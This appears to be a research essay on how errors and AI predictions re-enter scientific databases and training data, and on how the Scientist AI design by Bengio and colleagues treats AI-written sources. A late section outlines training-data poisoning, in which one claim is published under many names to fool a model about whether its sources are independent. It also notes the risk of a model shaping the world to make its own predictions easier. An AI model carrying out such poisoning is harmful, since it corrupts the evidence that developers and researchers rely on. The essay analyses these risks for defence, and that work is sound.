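In 2002, Gilks and colleagues modelled chains of such errors, a process they called percolation. In their model, programs copy annotations from similar proteins, whose annotations may themselves be copies, and users generally can't tell how a protein got its annotation. They concluded that the database's quality steadily deteriorates. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended the theory to databases with several levels.

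A much simpler model shows how the errors build up. Start with N₀ correct entries. Each new entry copies its annotation from a randomly chosen existing one, and the copying makes a correct annotation wrong with probability e. Wrong annotations stay wrong. When the database has grown to N entries, the share of correct ones is about

(N₀/N)^e

If e, the chance that a copying step introduces an error, is 5% and the database grows a thousandfold, 71% of its annotations are correct. Errors accumulate because the average entry is by then about seven copies away from an experiment (the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9).

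These numbers are only illustrative, because real programs copy from close relatives, but they can be used to compare remedies. If programs copied only from tested entries, 95% of copied annotations would be correct however large the database became, because each would be one step from an experiment. The database would have to label which entries were tested and which were copied. Some proteins have no close tested relative, and these would have to be left unnamed or named with a higher risk of error.

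New experiments are a slower remedy if nobody labels which entries were tested. Suppose laboratories test 10% of new entries, and programs annotate the rest by copying from any entry, tested or not. After the database grows a thousandfold, 80% of its annotations are correct, and that share eventually levels off at 69%. If laboratories test only 1% of new entries, the share is 72% after the same growth and eventually levels off at 17%.

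### Misannotation rates in enzymes

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often real annotations were wrong. They collected 7,255 sequences that four databases had assigned to 37 enzyme families, all of which laboratories had studied in detail. They counted a sequence as misannotated unless it matched the known patterns of both its superfamily (a larger group of related families) and its family, contained the amino acids needed for the reaction, and scored high enough against a statistical model of the family.

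In the three databases that relied mostly on programs, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the superfamily. For ten of the families, more than 80% of the annotations in at least one database were wrong. In Swiss-Prot, the rate was close to zero for most families, but curators missed some errors. For example, a soybean protein had the wrong enzyme name even though a published experiment had identified it correctly.

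About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR, one of the automated databases, were overpredictions. For example, an annotation might name a specific reaction when the evidence showed only that the protein belonged to a certain superfamily. A broader label would have been correct but less useful, which probably explains why programs and submitters so often chose one that was too specific.

The share of newly submitted NR sequences with wrong annotations rose from almost none in 1993 to about 40% in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues also found early errors where similar proteins were later added with the same wrong label. This fits the percolation model but does not prove it, because a method that mislabels one protein will probably mislabel its close relatives the same way without copying. NR's records did not show how each protein got its label, so nobody could tell the two explanations apart.

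The four checks seem reliable. In a blind test, they had correctly classified 26 of 27 proteins that laboratories characterised later. Published experiments contradicted only six of 1,155 supposed errors, though most of those proteins had probably never been tested. But the error rates are probably higher than those for proteins in general, because each of these superfamilies contains similar enzymes that carry out different reactions, which makes them harder to annotate than many other proteins.

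When 111 of the wrong NR annotations were checked again later, 107 had not changed. NR is partly an archive of what researchers submitted, so its staff usually cannot correct an annotation that belongs to the submitter.

Another study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, used laboratory tests to examine 122 representative proteins from a single class of enzymes and found four activities that did not match the proteins' labels. It concludes that at least 78% of the class may be misannotated. This figure is less certain than the laboratory results because it extends them to untested proteins using similarity and predicted structural parts.

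### Names from a language model

Programs that annotate by similarity leave a protein "uncharacterized" if they find no good match. Since 2022, UniProt has named many of these proteins with ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research that translates an amino acid sequence into an English name. EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation* announced over 40 million new annotations. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report a total of more than 28 million proteins. Neither explains the difference, though UniProt has been limiting redundant entries.

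ProtNLM is a clear case of re-entry because it learned partly from names predicted by earlier programs. In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), Andreea Gane of Google Research explained that its developers trained it on names from both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL. They first removed or standardised names that seemed unsuitable. This can remove a badly formed name, but it will usually miss a well-formed name on the wrong protein.

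UniProt labels the names predicted by ProtNLM and lets users list them all. In 2022, however, a protein's page did not show the model's confidence score for the name, and users had to run a separate program to see the score and the ten most likely names. A second program looked for supporting evidence by searching the pages of that protein and related ones for the predicted name. A match with a related protein may be weak evidence, because that protein's name could be a copy or part of ProtNLM's training data.

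There is little public evidence on how often ProtNLM is wrong. Gane acknowledged that such models can produce plausible but incorrect predictions, and that people often know too little about a protein to judge its new name. Elena Speretta, a curator who helped evaluate the model, called its annotations "overall remarkably good". But *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, a 2025 review, cited only a draft by the developers as evidence of ProtNLM's performance.

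UniProt's older, rule-based systems are easier to correct than a language model, whose mistakes have no common source that a curator could edit. Bateman and colleagues report that 9,141 new rules in one system generated 119,579,654 predictions, or about 13,000 per rule. One bad rule can therefore produce many wrong predictions, but curators who find it can correct it and recalculate all of them.

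### An enzyme model checked by hand

The developers of another model, DeepECTransformer, used it to predict the functions of over 450 poorly understood proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*. They gave each protein a full enzyme number, a four-part code whose last part often specifies the exact molecule the enzyme acts on. They tested three of the predictions in the laboratory. Finding the function of even one such protein usually takes years, so this would have been a major advance.

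de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of the predictions against the literature and several databases.

| Result of the check | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less specific than UniProt | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
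| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by other evidence | 119 |
| Same enzyme number wrongly given to several proteins | 126 |

They therefore judged 245 predictions, or 54%, to be wrong. Of the 136 that were already in UniProt, 121 matched its enzyme number exactly. The model had mostly repeated its training data in these cases, since 87% of the matches were in the version of UniProt used for training.

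Some of the mistakes were easy for a biologist to spot. The model labelled one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, a molecule that *E. coli* does not produce. It labelled 12 others as histidine kinases, a common type of enzyme, although none of them resembled known histidine kinases and experiments had already shown that eight did something else. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that the model uses frequent labels when it cannot find a useful pattern. They then estimated how much each amino acid had influenced the predictions. A few positions stood out in the correct predictions but hardly any did in the wrong ones, and developers might be able to use this difference to flag likely errors.

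The three laboratory tests were also less convincing than they first appeared. One prediction held up, and the second remained uncertain. In the third, the model had assigned a protein called YciO the same function as its relative TsaC. YciO carried out TsaC's reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly, and experiments in living cells had shown that it does not do TsaC's job. The test showed that YciO can catalyse the reaction, but readers of the database label would assume that this is its function.

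The 54% applies to proteins that other methods had failed to explain, so the model may do much better on ordinary enzymes. But de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues may also have counted too many predictions as correct. They accepted 136 because they matched UniProt, so any wrong label the model had learned from UniProt would have been counted as correct.

### Whether evidence codes survive

The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do, attaches an evidence code to each annotation. IDA ("inferred from direct assay") marks an annotation based on a laboratory test. ISS ("inferred from sequence similarity") marks one based on a sequence comparison that a curator has reviewed, and IEA ("inferred from electronic annotation") marks one that no curator has reviewed individually.

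These codes give some indication of how reliable an annotation is. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, deliberately added errors to curated annotations and measured how much this reduced agreement between similar sequences. From this they estimated that 49% of the annotations based on sequence similarity were already wrong, compared with 13% to 18% of the others. The method is indirect and the data are from 2006, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a world model should not treat the two groups alike.

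The evidence codes help only if users copy them along with the annotations. People often download protein sequences as FASTA files, which have a single header line for each protein. UniProt's header gives the protein's name and shows whether the entry is in Swiss-Prot or TrEMBL, but it leaves out the evidence for the name. By contrast, when MaizeGDB, a database of maize genes, imported names from ProtNLM, it put the previous UniProt descriptions and the new ProtNLM ones in separate columns of its file, so users can tell them apart.

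Model developers also differ in which database entries they train on. ProtNLM's training data included unreviewed names, whereas in *Prot2Text-V2*, Fei, Chatziannastasis and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe protein functions using about 250,000 entries, all from Swiss-Prot. That is a sensible precaution, but Swiss-Prot also includes predictions that curators have evaluated, so its reviewed statements are not necessarily based on measurements.

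Even a correct evidence code may not show which experiment a statement depends on. If programs copy one tested function to a hundred proteins, all hundred annotations can be correctly coded as "similarity" while resting on a single test. *On Patterns and Re-Use in Bioinformatics Databases* (2017) points out that databases usually attach references to a whole record, which may contain many statements. In *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) tried to work out where annotations came from by tracking identical sentences across UniProt entries. This method can reveal copying, but it would miss reworded annotations.

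### Predicted structures as training data

Training on predictions has worked much better for protein structure. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Its developers first trained a network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank and used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking about 75% of its examples from the predictions and 25% from experiments. Jumper and colleagues (2021) call this self-distillation and report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that it considerably improved accuracy.

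The developers filtered the predictions by confidence. For each pair of amino acids, the first network gave probabilities for different distances between them. If these were close to the usual probabilities for any two amino acids with the same separation along a chain, the prediction contained little information specific to that pair. They used this comparison to score each amino acid and left low-scoring ones out of the training target.

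The gain does not contradict the proof that a model's output adds no new evidence. The sequences were real data, even though nobody had measured their structures. The second network also had to reproduce the predictions from incomplete inputs, which is harder than copying them. The developers measured the improvement against experimental structures, so they would have noticed if the second network had only become more confident.

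In *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures*, Hsu and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit of training on predicted structures. Their model predicts a protein's sequence from its structure, the reverse of AlphaFold's task. With 12 million AlphaFold structures added to its training data, it recovered 51% of the amino acids in test proteins, almost ten percentage points more than earlier methods. The added structures were machine-made, but the sequences the model had to predict were natural. By contrast, the chest X-ray system that deteriorated in the experiment by He and colleagues was trained on real images and generated reports.

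Later structure models can inherit features of earlier ones. AlphaFold 3 at first tended to predict false compact shapes for parts of proteins that have no fixed structure. Its developers added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version, which usually showed such parts as long loops, to the training data, and the new model learned to do the same. This greatly reduced the problem, but the loops come from the earlier model's predictions, not from measurements. *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding* (2025) reports that AlphaFold's structures are more regular than experimental ones, which can harm models that depend on fine geometric detail. Neither case shows a specific wrong structure passing from one model to the next.

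Filtering predicted protein structures by confidence score cannot remove errors in the predictions that score highly. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold predictions with experimental data and found that some with very high confidence scores had the wrong overall shape or local details. Such errors could matter more as predictions accumulate. Human Progress' *open source model predicts shape of 1 billion proteins* describes a new collection of over a billion predicted structures, while laboratories have determined only a few hundred thousand.

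### Predicted crystals and an automated laboratory

In materials science, neural networks in a Google DeepMind system called GNoME proposed crystals that might be stable. Researchers checked these by calculating their energies with density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical approximation, then used the results as training data for the next round of predictions. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant and colleagues (2023) reported 381,000 new stable crystals. By the last round, more than 80% of the structures that the networks selected passed the DFT check.

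DFT is a real check because it can reject a proposed crystal, but it is still a calculation. A crystal it finds stable may be impossible to make or already known in a slightly different form. Merchant and colleagues noted that other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures, which is encouraging, but that number is only about 0.2% of the number of new crystals on the list. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many contained scarce radioactive elements, for example. Their objection is partly about what counts as a material, so it does not show that the DFT energies are wrong.

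Szymanski and colleagues (2023) originally reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 predicted materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Machine-learning models then interpreted the X-ray patterns of the products to decide whether each attempt had succeeded.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined those patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The automated analysis often fitted the data poorly. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metal atoms randomly share the same positions. The predicted structures gave each metal its own ordered position, and the analysis didn't properly test whether this was correct. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, replied that it was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do,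 and acknowledged that people could analyse the patterns better. The X-ray measurements were real either way, so a later model could still learn from the patterns, but one trained only on the list of 41 successes would learn the software's interpretation as if it were a result.

### Why structure prediction did better

AlphaFold's confidence estimates are much harder to lose than ProtNLM's, because each structure file includes a score for every amino acid. The predictions also have their own database, separate from the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. Someone training a model on AlphaFold's output can therefore give doubtful parts less weight or remove them, without reconstructing where the data came from.

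Structure prediction also has regular independent tests. Every two years, teams in a competition called CASP predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. A model that had learned to repeat its own mistakes with high confidence would do badly there.

Protein function gets fewer new checks per prediction. Swiss-Prot grew from 562,119 entries in early 2020 to 574,627 in January 2026, a net gain of about 2,000 a year. Curators also update older entries, so this understates their work. But ProtNLM has named more than 2,000 proteins for every entry Swiss-Prot gained in those six years, and most of those names will probably never be tested experimentally.

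## The Scientist AI proposal and its treatment of AI-written sources

The Scientist AI design separates claims from facts throughout a world model's training data, much as AlphaFold's predictions are stored in a different database from measured structures. Bengio and colleagues allow only two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of an executed computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent said something, with the source, venue and date, but not whether the statement is true.

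They call the conversion of ordinary documents into these records contextualisation. The gene review might become "In a review published in this journal in March 2025, this author stated that the gene affects the disease." That record is true even if the gene does not affect the disease. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) puts claims in scientific papers in the same category as tweets, so publication in a journal does not make a claim a fact. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has learned about the world, not just what a person would say.) If the laboratory that tested the gene released its measurements, those could enter as factual observations.

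### How the model estimates whether a claim is true

The truth of the gene claim is a latent variable, which the model never observes and has to infer. During training, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might explain a record. If the record is that an author asserted X, the Explainer must propose "X is true" and can add other statements, such as "the author copied X from an earlier review". The main network, the Predictor, gives each statement a probability, and training moves these probabilities toward the posterior given all the records.

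Users can then ask whether an author would write that the gene affects the disease, which is a question about people, or whether the gene actually affects the disease. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an ordinary language model can answer only the first kind of question.

In psychology or history, nearly every record would be a communication act, so the model might never learn what a factual question means there. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's rule makes the model practise on such claims anyway. The model would learn the factual form from mathematics, programs and scientific data, then apply it elsewhere. When the model has too little information, Bengio expects it to give a probability far from both 0 and 1. That is the right behaviour for a question nobody has studied, but it offers less protection when a corpus contains many papers that agree because their claims were copied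 from one another.

Bengio and colleagues also expect facts to explain matching claims better than chains of people repeating one another. If a compound has a certain property, that one fact explains why people in different countries report it in different languages. They present this as an assumption that developers should test. AI-written papers weaken it. If a chatbot suggested the same claim to three authors, that one cause also explains all three papers, and the same chatbot may explain thousands of other claims.

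### Three papers that agree

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, argues that repeated flat-Earth claims would teach the model about the people who make them "without necessarily" leading it to treat the claims as true. The word "necessarily" matters because a world model should become more confident in a result when independent researchers confirm it.

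Suppose three papers assert X, based on data the model has not seen. Each paper would assert X with probability 0.75 if X is true and 0.25 if X is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the prior odds are even and the papers are independent, the odds of X rise to 27 to 1, a probability of 0.964. If all three papers repeat one source with the same likelihood ratio, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

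Usually the model will not know which is the case. Let s be the probability, before it reads the papers, that they share a source. Then

P(all three assert X | X is true) = s × 0.75 + (1 − s) × 0.75³

P(all three assert X | X is false) = s × 0.25 + (1 − s) × 0.25³

With s = 0.5, these come to 0.586 and 0.133. Their ratio is 4.4, which gives a probability of 0.815. The same calculation for other values of s, and for ten papers that all assert X, gives these posteriors:

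| Initial chance of a shared source | Three papers | Ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.964 | 0.99998 |
| 5% | 0.941 | 0.879 |
| 50% | 0.815 | 0.763 |
| 100% | 0.750 | 0.750 |

If the initial chance of a shared source is 5%, ten agreeing papers justify less confidence in X than three do. Ten independent papers would all assert X only 6% of the time even if X were true, so perfect agreement suggests that they share a source. Agreement among three papers also makes a shared source more likely, raising an initial chance of 50% to 70%.

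A model that reasons this way could discount large numbers of repeated claims and still learn from replication. The example assumes that the papers are either all independent or all from one source, but a real literature usually contains a mixture.

The answer changes again if the shared source is the model's own earlier output. If the model still has the data behind that output, the three papers add nothing and the probability of X should stay at 0.5. So the model must account for both whether the papers share a source and what that source is. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two explanations for the papers, its own output and three independent studies, and assumes that its output would have asserted X half the time whether or not X is true. The correct probability of X is then 0.64, compared with 0.815 for an outside source.

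### From one training run to the next

Each training run uses a fixed dataset. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from adding the consequences of the model's predictions to the data during the run, or from choosing between versions of the model based on how their predictions turn out after release. They also exclude every causal model in which the current system's deployed predictions caused data already in the dataset. When the system reasons about releasing a prediction, it treats the release as an intervention, so its own answer cannot change the probabilities it assigns to past events. Ortega and colleagues proposed this remedy for self-delusion.

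These rules are mainly for safety. Without them, a model might learn to make predictions that change the world in ways that make its later predictions easier. They also stop the model from counting its own output as evidence within a run.

The rules do not stop one model's predictions from influencing a later model's training data. Suppose model A trains on a million records and then gives a high probability that a particular gene affects a disease. Three authors read this and repeat the claim in their papers. Under the design, those papers can enter the enlarged dataset for a later model, B, only as ordinary contextualised records. B's exclusion rule covers B's own predictions, but it has to allow A's prediction as a cause of the three papers, because it was one. B must therefore infer that the papers' claim came from A.

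Two features of the design would help. The enlarged dataset contains all the earlier records, so B has the data A used for its estimate. An exact posterior conditioned on where the papers came from would then give A's estimate no extra weight. The formal language also contains statements about the deployed predictions of every system version, so B could represent the hypothesis that A's prediction led to the papers.

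This works best if the developer keeps a log of A's responses to users and includes it in B's data. But most AI-written science comes from other companies' chatbots, whose conversations usually stay private. B could still generate hypotheses about those conversations but would have much less evidence for any particular hypothesis.

### Deciding what counts as a fact

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it. Whether a claim is recorded as a factual observation or a communication act matters a great deal, because the posterior treats every factual observation as certain. If the gene claim were recorded as a factual observation, its target probability would be 1 and no later experiment could lower it. A real measurement recorded as a communication act would only count for less than it should. Using communication acts by default,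 as Bengio and colleagues do, is therefore safer.

Bengio and his colleagues have not fully settled the boundary between verified facts and communication acts. They give the Earth's orbit around the Sun as an example of a verified fact, though it is a well-supported theory rather than a single measurement, a program output or a theorem. Elsewhere they say that scientific theories in publications should enter the training data as communication acts. On the podcast, Bengio suggested that scientific observations might need their own form, because an instrument can be noisy and an experimenter can cheat. Recording that a laboratory reported a certain value would allow for both possibilities.

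#### Computations run by AI

Running a program on a file establishes only what that program produces from that file. Bengio called the outputs of programs "not contestable", but an AI agent can choose the wrong statistical test or run the right one on mislabelled cell images. If the record says only that the code printed p = 0.03 for this file, it is still true. If contextualisation shortens this to "the gene is associated with the disease", a bad analysis has the same status as a theorem. The A-Lab's list of 41 successes could have been recorded as fact in this way.

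Accurate records can still mislead if only some of them are included. An agent can easily run 20 analyses of a gene that has no effect. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one gives a p-value below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A dataset that contains only that result would make the gene appear to have an effect, even though the record is accurate.

The mathematics partly allows for selective reporting. It includes a variable for which statement someone selected as each record, so an exact posterior could account for that selection. But Bengio and colleagues place these variables outside the causal models and do not explain how the system would learn that an agent had left out 19 results. A complete log of the agent's runs would be more dependable.

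#### Language models as labellers

The process has to be automated because people could not label a whole training corpus by hand. On the podcast, the host Rob Wiblin described a rough first version in which language models would label who said what, when and where. They would also compile a set of facts that almost everyone accepts, with some human oversight. Bengio answered, "that's exactly the plan."

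Using a language model to judge which claims are established could give AI output a new way back into training data, because a wrong judgement would enter the next model's training data as a certainty. Lean proofs and logs of program runs avoid this problem, because a developer can collect them without using a language model to judge whether they are true. Bengio named both as sources of hard facts, so a more careful version of the proposal could rely mainly on them.

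Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualisation may introduce rare errors. They recommend checks for suspicious observations and more uncertainty in the model's answers where safety is at stake. Bengio also said he was "pretty sure" that a small percentage of error would make little difference. That is plausible if the errors are scattered across unrelated subjects, but a language model that misjudges one kind of claim will probably do so throughout the corpus, and those errors will support one another.

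### Hidden sources and false dates

The metadata on a communication act lets the model weigh sources by their reliability, but is less useful for showing whether they are independent. The record of the gene review correctly names the researcher who wrote it, although the suggestion came from a chatbot. Unless she disclosed this, the record is accurate but doesn't show that her review relied on the chatbot. A detector of AI text would not reveal this either if she wrote the sentence herself.

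The model would then have to estimate the chance of a shared source from general patterns in the literature. In the example with three papers, an estimate of 5% gives 0.941 and one of 50% gives 0.815. Nobody has measured that chance for scientific claims, and it cannot be calculated from word counts.

False dates could do more damage. Bengio and colleagues require causal models to respect the recorded order of events, so a cause cannot have a later date than its effect. This is sensible if the dates are right, but most of the Zenodo records that Brzozowski and Chung found were backdated. If a chatbot from 2025 wrote a paper dated 2021 and contextualisation copied the stated year, the system would have to rule out the chatbot as the source, and the paper would look more independent than it is.

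Recording when Zenodo registered the document would avoid this. When an audience member asked about attackers who manipulate the data, Bengio replied that developers must secure the pipeline and check that text comes from the web page listed in its record. For the Zenodo papers, such a check would confirm that Zenodo hosted the document, but not who wrote it or when.

### Inferring dependence from shared mistakes

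A model without reliable metadata may still be able to infer which sources copied from which. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, database researchers Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava (2009) developed a method for combining sources that give conflicting answers when some of them copy from others. This approach, called dependence-aware truth discovery, mainly uses shared mistakes as evidence of copying, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake.

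Suppose two databases each give the right answer 80% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the databases are independent, both give the right answer to 64% of questions and the same wrong answer to 0.4%. If one copies everything from the other, both give the right answer to 80% and the same wrong answer to 20%. Copying therefore makes a shared right answer 1.25 times as probable and a shared wrong answer 50 times as probable.

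The method has to simultaneously estimate which answers are wrong and which sources copy. It starts with a guess about the true answers, uses this to look for copying, gives copied answers less weight, and then estimates the true answers again. It repeats these steps until the results settle.

Copying is harder to detect in scientific claims. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two independent sources would both give it 4% of the time, and copying would make this only five times as probable. Two papers also seldom answer enough of the same questions for a pattern to show. Distinctive mistakes, such as an invented reference or the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", can provide much stronger evidence of copying. But if nearly all sources repeat the same error, the method may classify the error as true.

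The approach would also detect authors who share mistakes because they used the same chatbot. It might wrongly infer that one had copied the other, but it would still correctly give their agreement less weight.

The Scientist AI could reason this way too, since its causal models can include copying and it records each source separately. But Dong and colleagues' method always checks for copying, whereas the Explainer is only required to propose that the claim is true. An exact posterior would account for every possible history of the three papers, but the real system samples only a small number of explanations. If none of them includes a shared source, it may treat the papers as independent and answer 0.964. Bengio and colleagues could reduce this risk by also requiring the Explainer to propose a shared source whenever several records make the same claim.

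### What the accuracy argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor will approach the Bayesian posterior and will rarely be confident when the posterior is not. They also say that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. A prior that gives too little weight to shared sources could therefore produce a model that is honest in their sense but still overconfident about the gene.

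The argument also requires that the dataset, as it grows, reveal more about how the world works, until it contains all the relevant information that observable facts could provide. A million new papers that repeat old claims would add a million communication acts but very little information about genes. If laboratories keep publishing new measurements, the requirement may still hold in the long run. But a result about unlimited data does not show how well the model would do with the mixture of measurements and repeated claims available in 2026.

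Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has selected the data to produce a particular effect when people use the model. They consider such an attack difficult to carry out, and the same effect very unlikely to arise by accident. A paper mill has no need to care what later models learn, so its papers would satisfy this assumption but could still mislead the model.

Bengio and colleagues respond to deliberate poisoning by treating a false document as evidence only that some source made a statement, so the model has to weigh the claim against other explanations. This should work well against one strange document. An attacker who publishes the same claim under many names, with small differences in wording and data, would be harder to resist, because the attack targets the model's judgement of whether sources are independent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not rule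 out attacks that systematically affect the training data or the contextualisation process.

### Planned experiments

Bengio described two kinds of experiment on the podcast, before the 2026 paper came out. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch on contextualised data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same documents. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model with the new data format and training objective.

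The second approach is cheaper and should give a more capable model, but Bengio said it loses the mathematical guarantees. It also has a particular problem with AI-written sources, because the existing model has already learned from unlabelled text, perhaps including the gene review and the papers that cite it, and fine-tuning may not undo this. The full design starts from random weights for related reasons.

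Bengio said LawZero had found early on that most of the open-weight models it tried scored lower on standard benchmarks after even a little fine-tuning on anything. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. These drops make it difficult to tell whether contextualised training reduces a model's real ability.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe the system as work in progress, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The 2026 paper lists validating contextualisation empirically among its open tasks. It suggests asking about the same claim in factual and communication form, and checking whether answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A model could pass all these tests and still double-count, because none of them varies whether the sources are independent.

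LawZero could test this with the three papers. A model that weighs them correctly should output 0.75 if the records state that the authors shared a source, and 0.964 if the records state that each author tested X separately. A third version of the records, with no statement about the sources, would show the model's default assumption.
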